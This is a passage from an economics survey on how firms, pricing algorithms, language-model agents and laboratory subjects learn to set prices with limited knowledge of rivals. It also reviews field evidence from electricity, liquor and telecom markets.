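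Baek and colleagues also simulated 801 rental homes in Boston, using a demand model based on an earlier study of the rental market. Each home has its own owner, who sees only that home's past rents and demand. After 50 rounds of experiments and 450 of fitted rents, the median rent was above the equilibrium for most starting levels between 20% below it and 30% above it. In a separate test of shorter horizons, five rounds of fitted rents were enough to push rents above equilibrium. Joint profit maximisation would have raised rents by roughly 25%. The simulation can't show whether Boston's actual rents are too high, because Baek and colleagues chose costs that make the observed rents an equilibrium.

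These sellers don't know their own demand accurately, and they may be better off not knowing it. If both charge 6 and only firm 1 discovers its true demand curve, it gains from cutting its price, but only until firm 2 reacts. If both discover their true curves, they end up charging 4 and are both worse off, as Pindyck's snowmobile makers were.

### Sellers who keep experimenting

Sellers in Baek and colleagues' model stop their independent experiments after the first phase, but Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, study sellers who experiment indefinitely. Each seller repeatedly varies its price slightly around its current level, records its sales and whichever rival prices it can see, and fits a linear demand curve to that batch of data. It then moves its price part of the way towards the best price under that curve.

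If sellers see all their rivals' prices, or if the rivals they can't see experiment independently, Light and Wang prove that prices converge to the Nash equilibrium, under conditions on demand that keep sellers from overreacting to each other. Nobody needs to know a rival's costs, sales or way of reasoning. If a seller can't see a rival's price and their experiments are correlated, its estimate of its own demand is biased in the way described above. In the running example, suppose neither firm sees the other's price and their experiments are equally large, with correlation r. Then B is 2 − r, and the price converges to

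12/(3 − r),

which is 4 when r is 0, 4.8 when r is 0.5 and 6 when r is 1. Each firm behaves as if its rival would match a fraction r of any change in its price. Economists have long used such "conjectural variations" as an assumption about what firms believe, but here they come out of the data the firms collect.

Firms' price experiments can be correlated even if the firms don't plan them together. Light and Wang point out that online marketplaces limit how often sellers can update prices, that repricing software often resets many sellers' prices at night, and that events like Black Friday move many prices at once. Correlation can also push prices below the equilibrium. Suppose small sellers all watch one large seller's price but not each other's. After a small seller accounts for the large seller's price, the remaining price movements of its other rivals may tend to run opposite to its own.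 It then overestimates how many buyers it would lose by raising its price.

### Beliefs about the rival

A seller can also include its rival in its model and learn what to expect from it. The simplest rule is to respond to the rival's past prices, as in the adjustment process that moves both firms' prices from 6 towards 4 in the running example. If each firm responds to the average of its rival's past prices instead of the latest one, prices fall more slowly and are still about 4.02 after a hundred rounds.

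Coughlan and Mantrala (1992), in *Dynamic Competitive Pricing Strategies*, objected that models with full information imply that rivals reach the Nash equilibrium immediately, contrary to experiments and casual observation of markets. They instead studied how competitors without full information learn and update their strategies. These competitors took some time to settle, and they settled at an equilibrium that was neither the Nash nor the collusive one.

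Beliefs about rivals can lead to such an outcome if the firms never test them. In the running example, both firms charge 4.8 if each believes that the other would match half of any price change. Neither then changes its price, so neither finds out that the belief is wrong.

The firms in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* get much better evidence. Each firm draws a new cost every round from a distribution whose general shape is common knowledge but whose average nobody knows. The firms start with different beliefs about that average and play the Bayesian equilibrium that follows from their current beliefs. All the costs then become public, and the firms update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

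In the simulated market with linear demand, costs lie between 0.5 and 1.5 and average 1. One firm initially believes that the average is around 0.65, and the other that it is around 1.35. The largest difference between their prices and those of firms that know the true distribution is typically about 0.02 after one round and about 0.0008 after 500. Prices in this market are around 2.65, so even the difference after one round is less than 1% of the price.

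This design removes the common prior but keeps most of the other knowledge assumptions. The firms know the demand curves, each other's beliefs and each other's attitudes to risk, and they calculate an equilibrium in every round. They also see every rival's past costs, which few real firms do. The result therefore shows that firms can do without a known cost distribution if they have nearly all the other knowledge that pricing models assume.

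### Learning from profits alone

Other simulated sellers have no model of demand or of their rivals. They try prices, observe their own profits and choose the more profitable prices more often. The debate about collusion by such algorithms largely began with a 2020 article by Emilio Calvano and three co-authors, which used Q-learning. A Q-learning seller keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation it distinguishes. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and adjusts the estimate for the price it charged after seeing the result.

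As Baek and colleagues recount, Calvano's sellers reached prices above the equilibrium and kept them there by rewarding high prices and punishing price cuts. This resembles Friedman's strategy for repeated games, except that nobody gave the sellers the strategy or told them that their rivals had it. But the result is highly sensitive to how the researcher defines a situation, how much weight future profits get and how often the sellers experiment. Q-learning also takes long and costly training, and simpler pricing methods outperform it, so it may not be what most firms use.

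Prices can also rise without any punishment. If each firm in the running example can again charge only 4 or 6, charging 4 earns more whatever the rival charges. But if the two firms always happen to choose the same price, each sees a profit of 32 when it charges 4 and 36 when it charges 6, so it learns to charge 6. In 2021, Karsten Hansen and colleagues found this kind of synchronisation between two simulated sellers that ran the same trial-and-error algorithm in a market without random shocks. The sellers made identical choices from the third round on.

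That coincidence is fragile. Baek and colleagues describe a related study in which sellers' profit estimates became linked only if the sellers learned slowly enough, and the link could disappear when the learning rates changed. They also report a proof by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner that a class of profit-learning algorithms converges to the Nash equilibrium in repeated price competition. These algorithms estimate what each price would have earned across all past rounds, including those in which the seller charged a different price, so they don't confuse the effect of the seller's own price with the rival's matching move. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, which contains that proof, notes that no comprehensive theory yet explains which algorithms reach a Nash equilibrium in which games.

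### Language models as sellers

Fish and colleagues (2024) and Keppo and colleagues (2025) examined whether large language models collude in similar ways. Unlike the sellers above, a language model starts with general knowledge about markets and can follow written instructions, so it is harder to specify what the seller knows.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, gave language-model agents written strategies that another model could revise. The agents competed by choosing quantities or bidding in auctions, not by posting prices. Each agent saw its own cost or valuation, its own results and public market statistics, but not its rivals' private information.

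In the auction, four agents started with rules such as bidding 90% of what the item was worth to them, while the equilibrium bid was 75%. Under the proposed method, an agent adopts a revised strategy only if it earns more than the old one by a large enough margin in matched simulations. Over 15 rounds of revision, these agents stayed close to the equilibrium, while agents that revised without this test drifted away from it. In the quantity game, both groups moved towards the equilibrium. On a scale where 1 is the equilibrium response to an agent's own cost, the tested strategies reached 0.89 and the untested ones 0.52.

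However, in the matched simulations, the procedure that chose the agents' strategies used saved copies of the rivals' actual strategies. The agents never saw these copies, but a real firm would not have them at all. Zhang and colleagues therefore show that language models can approach an equilibrium without knowing rivals' costs when they have an outside source of information about how a new strategy would perform against those rivals.

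### How much depends on the learning rule

The table applies several of these rules to the running example with zero costs. In every row, both firms use the same rule.

| What each firm does | What it uses | Where the price settles |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the rival's average past price | Its own demand curve and the rival's past prices | 4 |
| Fits a line after small early experiments around 3 | Its own prices and sales | 6 |
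| Fits a line after small early experiments around 5 | Its own prices and sales | 5 |
| Keeps experimenting, independently of its rival | Its own prices and sales | 4 |
| Keeps experimenting, with a correlation of 0.5 | Its own prices and sales | 4.8 |
| Tries 4 and 6 in step with its rival | Its own profits | 6 |

Firms with the same information can thus end up anywhere from 4 to 6. Several of these simulations show that firms can reach the equilibrium without knowing each other's payoffs. They can't show that ignorance of rivals raises prices in general, because the result changes with the learning rule even when what firms know stays the same.

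The outcome can also depend on how many firms use a rule. Anufriev and colleagues mix sellers who fit a line with "gradient learners", who move their price in whichever direction raises profit, by an amount proportional to the slope of their profit. If gradient learners settle, they are at a best response, but they may not settle. In the running example, a firm that changes its price by 0.45 times the slope settles if its rival's price is fixed. If the rival uses the same rule and starts at a different price, both firms overshoot by more with each change.

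Anufriev and colleagues then let firms switch to the rule that has earned more. As long as gradient learning is stable, it usually earns more than fitting a line, so firms take it up. When too many firms use it, prices become unstable and profits fall, so firms go back to fitting lines. The cycle can repeat indefinitely.

A firm might also choose its pricing rule with the rival's rule in mind. Baek and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues about a firm that commits to any "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one that in the long run does at least as well as the best fixed price. If the rival prices roughly optimally against that algorithm, prices end up above the competitive level without any threats. In the running example, suppose firm 2 will learn its best response to whatever steady price firm 1 charges. Firm 1 then does best by charging about 4.29, and firm 2 settles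 at about 4.07. Firm 1 earns 32.1 and firm 2 earns 33.2, compared with 32 each in equilibrium. Firm 1 has to know how firm 2's price responds to its own, but it can learn this by watching firm 2's prices, without learning firm 2's costs.

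## Laboratory experiments on prices and information about rivals

In a laboratory experiment, people set the prices, whereas simulated sellers follow rules written by the researcher. The participants are usually students, who keep part of the profit they make. As in a simulation, the experimenter sets demand and costs, and can change one thing that sellers know while leaving the rest of the market as it was. Researchers can rarely isolate such a change in market data, because firms that know more about their rivals also tend to differ in other ways.

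### Early experiments with two sellers

In *Experimental Analysis of a Duopoly Situation from the Standpoint of Mathematical Learning Theory*, Suppes and Carlsmith (1962) paired 40 Stanford students, and each pair played the only two makers of a calculating machine. A seller could charge 4 or 6 and make at most six machines per round, and total demand was 12 minus the price. If both charged 6, each earned 18 on average before fixed costs, and if both charged 4, each earned 16. A seller who charged 4 against a rival's 6 earned 24 and left the rival with 9 on average. A seller therefore earned more by charging 4, whatever the other seller charged.

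The pairs played 200 rounds, and after each one the experimenter announced both sellers' profits. Ten pairs also heard both prices. This made no noticeable difference, and sellers in both groups drifted towards the low price. Pairs that had just both charged 4 did so again 72% of the time in the first 100 rounds and 88% of the time in the last 100. One pair that heard the prices stayed at 6 for about 40 rounds, but no other pair stayed there for more than a few.

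The two groups differed less than the design suggests, because sellers who weren't told their rival's price could usually work it out from total sales, though only one of them seemed to do so. The instructions also described the students as "strict competitors" who weren't allowed to form a monopoly, which may have discouraged them from charging 6. Suppes and Carlsmith thought that two experienced businesspeople might well have settled on the high price.

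They explained the prices by learning rather than by best responses. The more a seller had just earned from a price, the more likely the seller was to repeat it, roughly as the simulated sellers that learn from profits alone do. But these students did not need to learn the game from their profits, because the experimenter had described demand, costs and capacity to both members of each pair. The experiment varied only what each student saw of the other's actions.

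In experiments published in 1963, Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel varied what sellers knew about each other's profits. Some sellers in their price markets saw only their own profit table, and others also saw their rival's. *Testing Oligopoly Theory in the Lab* (Georgantzís, 2006) reports that sellers who saw only their own table tended to converge to the Nash equilibrium that theorists derive by assuming complete information, while sellers who saw both tables charged more than the equilibrium price.

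The running example suggests why. A firm that sees only its own table knows that it would earn more if both firms charged 6 than if both charged 4. But it can't tell whether its rival would also earn more, so it has little reason to expect the rival to go along with a higher price. If each firm sees both tables, it can tell that both would gain from raising prices together.

Later experiments on differentiated products gave sellers even less information. In a 1968 experiment by Dolbear and colleagues, some sellers didn't know how their competitors' prices affected their own profits, but their average prices weren't significantly different from those of sellers who did. Georgantzís also describes a 1998 experiment by Aurora García-Gallego in which sellers learned by trial and error over 35 rounds. They tried to keep prices high, but most ended up with prices close to the equilibrium.

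Trial and error worked less well when one seller controlled several products. Such a seller should charge more than separate sellers would, because some customers who leave one of its products buy another. García-Gallego and Georgantzís found in 2001 that sellers instead charged prices closer to the equilibrium for separate sellers. They came close to the higher equilibrium prices only when a rule made them move their products' prices together. So people can find the equilibrium in simple markets without the knowledge that theory assumes, but not in every market.

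### Seeing each rival's price and profit

*Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly markets?* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2000) tested two opposing arguments about how information about rivals affects competition. George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cuts are the main obstacle to collusion, so firms that can see each other's prices should find it easier to keep prices high. Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1997 that the same information could make a market more competitive if firms use it to copy whichever rival earned the most.

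The 96 subjects played in groups of four for 40 rounds. Half of the groups set prices and half set quantities, with the same demand and a unit cost of 2. All subjects knew the demand and costs. After each round, six groups in each half learned only their rivals' average choice, and the other six also learned each rival's choice and profit. The table gives averages for the last 20 rounds.

| | Nash equilibrium | Sellers saw only their rivals' average choice | Sellers also saw each rival's choice and profit |
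|---|---|---|---|
| Price markets: price | 39.25 | 45.23 | 41.33 |
| Quantity markets: output per seller | 74.5 | 74.66 | 83.42 |
| Quantity markets: resulting price | 76.5 | 76.30 | 52.17 |

In the price markets, the extra information lowered the average price by about 4, which isn't statistically significant with six groups with the information and six without. The effect was large in the quantity markets, where every group with the extra information produced more than every group without it. No group in either kind of market came near the joint-profit price of 151, so these results don't support Stigler's argument.

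Copying explains the quantity result fairly well. As long as the price is above cost, the seller with the largest output earns the most, so sellers who copy the top earner expand output and push the price down. In the quantity markets with the extra information, 50% of choices were within 10% of the previous round's most profitable output, and only 32% were within 10% of the best response to what rivals had just produced. In the price markets the figures were 60% for copying and 64% for best responses, so copying explained choices no better than best responses did. Huck and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to copy a low price because it so obviously reduces their earnings on each unit. An earlier version of the study (Huck and colleagues, 1998) used quantity markets with identical goods. Total output also rose with the extra information, from 82.6 to 91.6, compared with an equilibrium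 of 79.2.

The experiment shows that prices approach the equilibrium when the game is common knowledge, but it doesn't show that common knowledge is the cause. The price was 45.23 and fell to 41.91 in the last five rounds, but subjects also had a profit calculator that returned the best response to any average price they entered. If four sellers start at 151 and keep entering the previous round's average, they are within 2 of the equilibrium price after five rounds, without thinking about a rival's costs or reasoning.

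The number of sellers may explain why information about rivals raised prices for Fouraker and Siegel but not for Huck and colleagues. Huck and colleagues review earlier quantity experiments and find that collusion is frequent with two sellers, rare with three and virtually absent with four. A seller who knows that everyone would gain from a higher price has little reason to raise its own if it doubts that three others will do the same. Fouraker and Siegel's quantity markets with three sellers fit this explanation, since output was close to equilibrium when sellers had incomplete information and higher when they had complete information.

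### Private costs and prices below equilibrium

In *Price Competition Under Cost Uncertainty*, Abbink and Brandts (2005) tested Spulber's model of identical products and private costs in laboratory markets with two, three and four sellers who met repeatedly. The model predicts that the price is above cost and falls as the number of sellers rises. In the earlier example with costs uniform between 0 and 1 and demand 1 − p, the expected market price is 0.56 with two sellers, 0.44 with three and 0.36 with four.

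Market prices fell as the number of sellers rose, and on average they stayed above cost. But sellers set lower prices than in equilibrium, whatever their number. Prices therefore matched neither Bertrand's prediction nor Spulber's, though Spulber's model correctly predicts the direction of the effects. The seller with the lowest cost also sometimes lost the market to a less efficient one, which never happens in the model's equilibrium because all sellers use the same pricing rule and a lower cost always means a lower price. Buyers gained from the low prices, but the waste from production by higher-cost sellers roughly offset this gain, so total surplus was close to the equilibrium level.

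Risk aversion is the traditional explanation for similar behavior in sealed-bid auctions, where people bid above the risk-neutral equilibrium. A cautious seller likewise accepts a smaller margin for a better chance of making the sale. In the simplest version of Spulber's model, with two sellers and fixed demand, a risk-neutral seller with a cost of 0.2 charges 0.60. If both sellers' utility is the square root of their profit, a common way to represent moderate caution, the same seller charges 0.47.

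Prices alone can't establish this. A seller who doesn't mind risk but is too pessimistic about winning, and treats an 80% chance as if it were 64%, would also charge 0.47, because squaring the probability changes the best price in exactly the same way as taking the square root of the profit. Füllbrunn, Janssen and Weitzel (2019), in *Risk aversion and overbidding in first price sealed bid auctions*, note that later studies offer other explanations for overbidding, and that some give risk aversion little or no role. They tested its role directly by varying the mix of risk attitudes among the bidders in an auction, and found a significant relationship between risk attitudes and overbidding. Risk aversion is therefore a plausible part of the explanation for Abbink and Brandts's low prices, but it may not explain the whole gap.

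Mistakes could also account for some of it. The lowest price wins the market, so sellers' errors lower the market price even if they average out to zero. Suppose two sellers should both charge 50, but each charges 45 or 55 with equal probability. The lower price is 45 three times out of four, so the market price averages 47.5. With four sellers it averages 45.6. Such mistakes would also explain why the most efficient seller sometimes lost.

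Mistakes can also raise prices, depending on the market. *Learning and Noisy Equilibrium Behavior in an Experimental Study of Imperfect Price Competition* considers two sellers in a market where the more expensive one keeps some of its customers. Bertrand's outcome is still the only Nash equilibrium, however many customers stay. But if sellers choose only approximately the best price, and make mistakes less often when those mistakes would lose them more profit, prices should be higher when the more expensive seller keeps more customers.

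The difficulty seems to come from uncertainty about costs, not from unequal costs. *Bertrand competition with asymmetric costs* (2012) reports laboratory support for the Nash prediction when sellers of identical products have different constant unit costs.

### Markets with many equilibrium prices

In Dastidar's model, where each extra unit costs more to make than the last, a range of prices can be equilibria. Abbink and Brandts (2008), in *24. Pricing in Bertrand Competition with Increasing Marginal Costs*, ran such markets in the laboratory with two, three and four identical sellers. Average prices fell as sellers were added but stayed well above the competitive level, where price equals the cost of the last unit. With more than two sellers, the most common market price was 24, which conventional equilibrium theories do not single out.

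Abbink and Brandts offer two explanations, that sellers copied successful rivals or that 24 stood out as a focal point. The earlier example with total demand of 10 − p and a cost of q²/2 shows how copying can hold a price in place. Suppose one of four sellers undercuts the others by charging 3.40. It has to serve the whole market and earns only 0.66, much less than it would earn by sharing. But the others earn nothing, so they copy the undercutter and the price falls. A seller that goes down to 3.20 loses 1.36 by serving the whole market, so the others don't copy it. Prices therefore stop falling near 3.33, the same break-even price that survives small doubts about what a rival will charge.

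Copying can still push the price lower if two sellers happen to cut to 3.20 together. They share the market and earn 5.1 each, and the other two can then copy them. Abbink and Brandts's imitation model likewise predicts that prices reach the competitive level in the long run. They ran three further treatments to separate the two explanations and found evidence of both, but imitation dominated in large, long-lasting markets.

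*Collusion in Experimental Bertrand Duopolies with Convex Costs* (Argenton and Müller, 2009) varied what sellers knew about profits in two-seller markets of this type. Sellers had equal costs in some markets and unequal costs in others, and in each case some had complete information about profits while others had incomplete information. Complete information led to higher prices that settled sooner when costs were unequal, but it affected neither prices nor how quickly they settled when costs were equal.

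A possible reason is that sellers with equal costs could manage without the information by assuming that their rival's costs were the same as their own. With unequal costs that assumption would have been wrong, so sellers needed the information to coordinate on a price. The later published version of *Collusion in experimental Bertrand duopolies with convex costs* concentrates on cost differences and finds that, if anything, unequal costs helped sellers reach higher prices. This goes against the usual view in competition policy that similar firms collude more easily.

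Results differ in quantity duopolies. In *Cournot meets Bayes-Nash* (2024), two sellers partly colluded when they had equal costs and complete information, but with either unequal costs or incomplete information, their outputs were very close to the one-shot equilibrium. Hiding costs thus made quantity competition tougher even between sellers with equal costs. A result about information in quantity markets may not hold in price markets and needs to be tested there.

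### Hiding costs from a possible entrant

In *Oligopoly limit-pricing in the lab*, Müller, Spiegel and Yehezkel (2009) studied limit pricing by two incumbents with the same private information. They ran 14 sessions at Tilburg University, each with 12 students and 48 rounds. In each round, two students played incumbents and a third played an entrant. All three firms had the same cost, which was equally likely to be low or high, and only the incumbents knew which. The entrant earned 18 by entering if the cost was low and 6 if it was high, and earned either 10 or 14 by staying out, depending on the session.

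A high cost makes entry unattractive here, so incumbents with a low cost would like to charge high prices and look like high-cost firms. With full information, they should charge 40 when the cost is low and 60 when it is high. A single incumbent could charge 60 in both cases, but two incumbents would both have to do so. If only one does, the entrant sees one price of 40 and one of 60 and has reason to be suspicious. One student complained afterwards that the other incumbent had not cooperated when the student tried a high price to confuse the entrant.

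Incumbents mostly charged 40 and 60 as predicted, and hiding the cost from the entrant had no significant effect on their prices. The entry rates for rounds 25 to 48 show that entrants inferred the cost from those prices fairly well.

| Entrant earns by staying out | Entrant knows the cost | Entry when the cost is low | Entry when the cost is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | 94% | 0% |
| 10 | No | 91% | 7% |
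| 14 | Yes | 84% | 2% |
| 14 | No | 68% | 7% |

The exception is the fall from 84% to 68% in the last two rows. An entrant who learned nothing from the prices would expect to earn 12 by entering, which is better than 10 but worse than 14, so entrants had more reason to stay out when unsure. Incumbents with a low cost also charged above 40 more often in these sessions, though they did so even when the entrant knew their cost, perhaps because they were trying to collude.

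The small effect of secrecy probably depends on having two incumbents. Müller and colleagues contrast their results with those of 1997 experiments by Cooper and colleagues, which had a single incumbent. Incumbents in those experiments at first ignored the threat of entry, then noticed that entrants were inferring costs from their prices and began to distort those prices.

### What identical instructions make common knowledge

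Experimenters who hide a seller's cost normally still tell everyone how the costs are drawn. If sellers hear this together, or know that they have all received the same text, it becomes common knowledge, like the cook's announcement at the barbecue. Huck and colleagues, for example, told participants, "you are all reading exactly identical instructions." Announcing the distribution of private costs in this way creates the common prior that Harsanyi had to assume. A test of Spulber's equilibrium needs that prior, so it can't show what sellers do when they don't know the probabilities of their rivals' costs, or don't know whether their rivals know those probabilities. Among the sellers in the experiments above, those of Fouraker and Siegel who saw only their own profit table came closer to that situation.

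Players who all know the rules of an experiment may still not know each other's motives. Some of Müller and colleagues' entrants knew that the cost was low and stayed out anyway. Several explained that staying out raised the incumbents' earnings by more than it lowered their own. The experimenter had fixed the money payoffs, but an incumbent who assumed that every entrant wanted to earn as much as possible would have been wrong about these students.

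To study higher-order beliefs, an experimenter could tell firm 2 the cost of firm 1 in half of the markets, without telling firm 1 whether its market was one of them. The effects might be very hard to detect. In the running example, a mistake of 3 about what the rival believed moved the price by 0.1, or 2.5%. In Huck and colleagues' price markets with less information, average prices varied between groups with a standard deviation of about 14% of the mean. With that much variation, an experimenter would need around 500 groups in each treatment to have a good chance of detecting a 2.5% difference, and Huck and colleagues had six. Effects would probably be easier to detect in markets where doubts grow along the chain of beliefs, such as those with four sellers choosing quantities.

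## Evidence from market data and from managers

An experimenter knows every seller's costs and what each seller has been told. An economist who studies a real market often sees only prices and quantities and has to infer costs and beliefs from them.

Suppose firm 1 in the running example charges 4.5. It might have a cost of 0 and expect firm 2 to charge 6, or it might have a cost of 1 and expect firm 2 to charge 4. The best response is 4.5 in both cases, and also for combinations in between, such as a cost of 0.5 and an expected price of 5. To infer the cost from the price, economists usually assume a Nash equilibrium, in which each firm's forecast is correct. If firm 2 charges 4, they conclude that firm 1's cost is 1 and its margin is 3.5. But if firm 1's cost is 0 and it wrongly expected firm 2 to charge 6, its margin is actually 4.5.

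Aguirregabiria and Jeon (2018), in *Firms' Beliefs and Learning*, review studies that drop the equilibrium assumption. They warn that researchers can then explain almost any outcome by choosing suitable beliefs for the firms, so these studies need extra data or other assumptions.

### Separating beliefs from costs

The most direct solution is to measure costs. If the economist knows the demand curve and firm 1's cost, the best-response formula can be turned around to give the price that firm 1 expects from firm 2:

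expected p2 = 4p1 − 12 − 2c1.

The economist can then compare this inferred expectation with what firm 2 actually charges. But the inference is sensitive to measurement errors. If the estimate of firm 1's cost is off by 0.5, the inferred expectation is off by 1, because firm 1 responds only weakly to its rival. Aguirregabiria (2020), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, notes that a firm's behavior reveals its beliefs only if its rivals' actions affect its profit. So where a firm loses little by misjudging its rival, an economist can learn little about its beliefs from its prices.

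Data on firms' costs are rare, so Aguirregabiria looks instead for something that changes the rival's cost without affecting the firm's own cost or demand, such as a wage agreement at firm 2. Suppose the agreement raises firm 2's cost from 0 to 3. If this is common knowledge, firm 2 raises its price by 1.6 and firm 1 raises its own by 0.4. If firm 1 doesn't change its price, the economist can infer, without knowing firm 1's cost, that it didn't expect firm 2's price increase. But this method reveals only changes in firm 1's expectations, so a firm that always expects its rival to charge 1 more than it does would look well informed.

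Aguirregabiria works this out for two firms that each choose a high or a low price. Let b be the probability firm 1 gives to its rival charging the high price. Let g0 be what firm 1 gains by charging the high price instead of the low one if the rival's price is low, and g1 what it gains if the rival's price is high. Its expected gain is

G = g0 + b(g1 − g0).

The economist can estimate G from how often firm 1 charges the high price, given an assumption about how the firm's private costs vary. But G is a single number, so it can't determine all three unknowns. Knowing the demand curves isn't enough to calculate g0 and g1, because they also include the cost of the extra units sold at the low price.

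Now suppose the data cover three levels of the rival's wage, w1, w2 and w3, which change b but not g0 or g1. Then

[G(w1) − G(w2)] / [G(w1) − G(w3)] = [b(w1) − b(w2)] / [b(w1) − b(w3)].

Because the unknown gains cancel out, the economist can compare the ratio with the rival's actual behavior. If the rival charges the high price 20%, 40% and 80% of the time at the three wages, the ratio should be 1/3 if firm 1 is right about its rival. Any other ratio means firm 1 is wrong, but a ratio of 1/3 doesn't prove it right, since a firm that believed the figures were 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same ratio.

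Economists can also assume that firms' beliefs are correct in one part of the data, usually after a market has settled down, then estimate costs there and use them to work out what firms believed earlier. Or they can assume a particular model of how firms reason and estimate how far each firm carries that reasoning. An older method, which Timothy Bresnahan proposed in 1982, treats a firm's view of its rivals as a fixed number and estimates that number from how prices respond to changes in demand. Aguirregabiria points out that this doesn't work for beliefs about a rival's price, because those beliefs should change with demand.

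### Studies of prices and bids

*Just starting out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2017) is the most detailed study of firms learning to price. It covers frequency response, a service in which power stations stand ready to adjust their output at short notice to keep the British grid stable. Stations used to have to provide it at a fixed price. From November 2005 they could name their own price each month, and National Grid, which ran the grid, paid each station its own bid. National Grid had warned that prices would rise, and they doubled within a year.

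The data cover 61 power stations owned by 29 firms over six years. The set of active stations and the amount of frequency response that National Grid bought stayed fairly stable until mid-2009, so Doraszelski and colleagues attribute the earlier changes in bids to learning. They distinguish three phases.

| Phase | Average price per megawatt-hour | Share of bids that change each month | Typical size of a change |
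|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 to February 2007 | Rises from £3.1 to £7.2 | About 40% | £1 to £3 |
| March 2007 to May 2009 | Falls to £4.8 | About 30% | About £1 |
| June 2009 to October 2011 | Between £4.3 and £5.1 | About 30% | About £0.5 |

At first, firms knew roughly what it cost them to provide the service, but not what their rivals would bid or how strongly National Grid would respond to price. Some experimented, some copied others and some left their bids unchanged for months. The head of energy management at Drax, the largest seller, recalled that "to some extent it was guess work". Drax's bids pushed the average price to its peak, and then two stations that had priced themselves out of the market cut their bids and took much of Drax's business. At the end of 2007 Drax raised its bid for exactly two months, then lowered it again when nobody followed.

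By the last phase, bids were consistent with a Nash equilibrium under complete information, and they stayed close to it when fuel prices and other conditions changed. Doraszelski and colleagues also tested models in which firms forecast rivals' bids from past bids and estimate demand from past sales. In the middle phase, these models predicted bids noticeably better than the equilibrium model did, especially when they gave recent bids more weight. In the last phase, the equilibrium model did about as well. None of the models could readily explain the first phase.

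This is good evidence that firms can reach an equilibrium without starting from common knowledge, but it took them three and a half to four years. They also had unusually good information, because National Grid published every station's bids and sales. The estimates of their costs assume that bids in the last phase were at least roughly rational, so the match with equilibrium in that phase isn't a completely independent test.

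The Texas electricity market provides a stronger check, because the data include firms' marginal costs. According to Aguirregabiria and Jeon, Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller used these data in 2008 to compare firms' actual bids with their best responses. In this market, each firm submits a schedule of how much power it will sell at each price, and all sellers receive the price at which supply meets demand. Large firms bid close to their best responses. Small firms submitted schedules that were too steep, so they sold little extra power even when the price made it profitable. This caused more waste than large firms' market power did.

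Cost data show that the small firms were making mistakes, but not whether they had misjudged their rivals or hadn't thought about them. Hortaçsu and Puller interviewed traders and concluded that small firms couldn't afford a sophisticated bidding department. The small firms' performance improved by about 10% a year.

In a later study of the same data, Hortaçsu, Puller and two co-authors estimated how many steps of reasoning each firm used. They used the cognitive hierarchy model, which resembles level-k reasoning except that each firm thinks its rivals are a mixture of all the lower levels. They assumed that a level-0 firm offers just the amount of power it has already contracted to supply, whatever the price. A level-1 firm expects all its rivals to do this, so it thinks it can hold back power and raise the price without its rivals selling more. As a result, it bids less competitively than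 it should. Firms at higher levels expect rivals to respond to the price, so they bid more competitively.

Aguirregabiria and Jeon report that a firm's size was the best predictor of its level of sophistication in this study, while its managers' education had a small effect. In the study's calculations, raising the least sophisticated firms to the level of the median firm would increase market efficiency by 9% to 16%. These figures depend on the assumption about level 0, which is plausible here because some firms submitted almost vertical schedules. But a firm might also do that because it can't easily change its output.

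Two other studies in the review show that firms may lack knowledge more basic than what a rival believes. After Washington State privatised liquor sales in 2012, grocery chains had to learn how to price a product they hadn't sold before. Huang, Ellickson and Lovett assumed that all retailers priced optimally by 2016, estimated their costs on that basis, and treated earlier deviations from optimal prices as mistakes. These mistakes cost inexperienced sellers as much as 13% of their profits. In this model, however, firms misjudge demand, so the study offers little evidence of what they believe about their rivals.

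A firm may not know its rivals' prices even when they are public. Ellison, Snyder and Zhang studied small retailers of computer parts on Pricewatch, a website that ranked sellers by price. A retailer that has just checked its rank should base its pricing decision on that rank alone, not on how long it has kept its old price. But the time since the last change helped predict price changes, which suggests that retailers often weren't checking their rank. For two of the three groups of retailers, checking the market cost about $65 each time, mostly in managers' attention, while entering a new price cost almost nothing.

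### Studies of entry and location

Other studies examine firms' decisions to enter a market rather than the prices they set. *Who thinks about the competition?* (Goldfarb and Xiao, 2010) studies which US cities firms chose to offer local telephone service in after a 1996 law opened the market to competition. It covers 234 cities with populations between 100,000 and 1 million. On average, 25 firms were licensed to operate in a city's state in 1998, but only two of them served the city. Firms tended to enter cities with fewer competitors if their chief executives were more experienced, had studied economics or business, or had attended a highly selective university.

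Goldfarb and Xiao explain this pattern with the cognitive hierarchy model. A level-0 firm ignores its rivals and enters any city that would be profitable for a monopolist. A level-1 firm expects all the others to do that, so it usually stays out. Firms at higher levels expect some rivals to stay out, so they enter more often than level-1 firms but less often than level-0 firms. A low average entry rate could mean either that competition hurts profits a lot or that firms are reasoning at particular levels. Goldfarb and Xiao separate these explanations by comparing firms facing the same city, since entry rates should differ widely if many firms are at levels 0 and 1.

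They estimate that firms used 2.6 steps of reasoning on average in 1998, with about 7.5% at level 0, 19% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and the rest higher. Among managers with little experience, the estimate was about 40% higher for those with a degree in economics or business. By 2002, after many firms had failed, the average was 4.35, which would put only about 1% of firms at level 0. But by then firms could also see where their rivals had entered earlier, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that managers were reasoning further ahead.

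Goldfarb and Xiao have to assume that a manager's education and experience affect profits only by improving forecasts of the competition. Otherwise, rivals might avoid cities where a well-run firm is likely to enter. In support of the assumption, they find that firms with better-educated and more experienced managers were more likely to survive overall, but not when compared with other firms that had entered similar cities with the same number of competitors. They still describe the assumption as strong.

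A similar study of internet providers shows how hard it is to tell these models apart. In 2009 Avi Goldfarb and Botao Yang examined which of two new kinds of modem, if any, providers adopted in 1997. Their cognitive hierarchy model gave an average of 2.67 steps of reasoning, but Aguirregabiria and Jeon note that it fitted the data no better than Bayesian equilibrium did. The estimate therefore measures how providers reasoned only if one already accepts the model.

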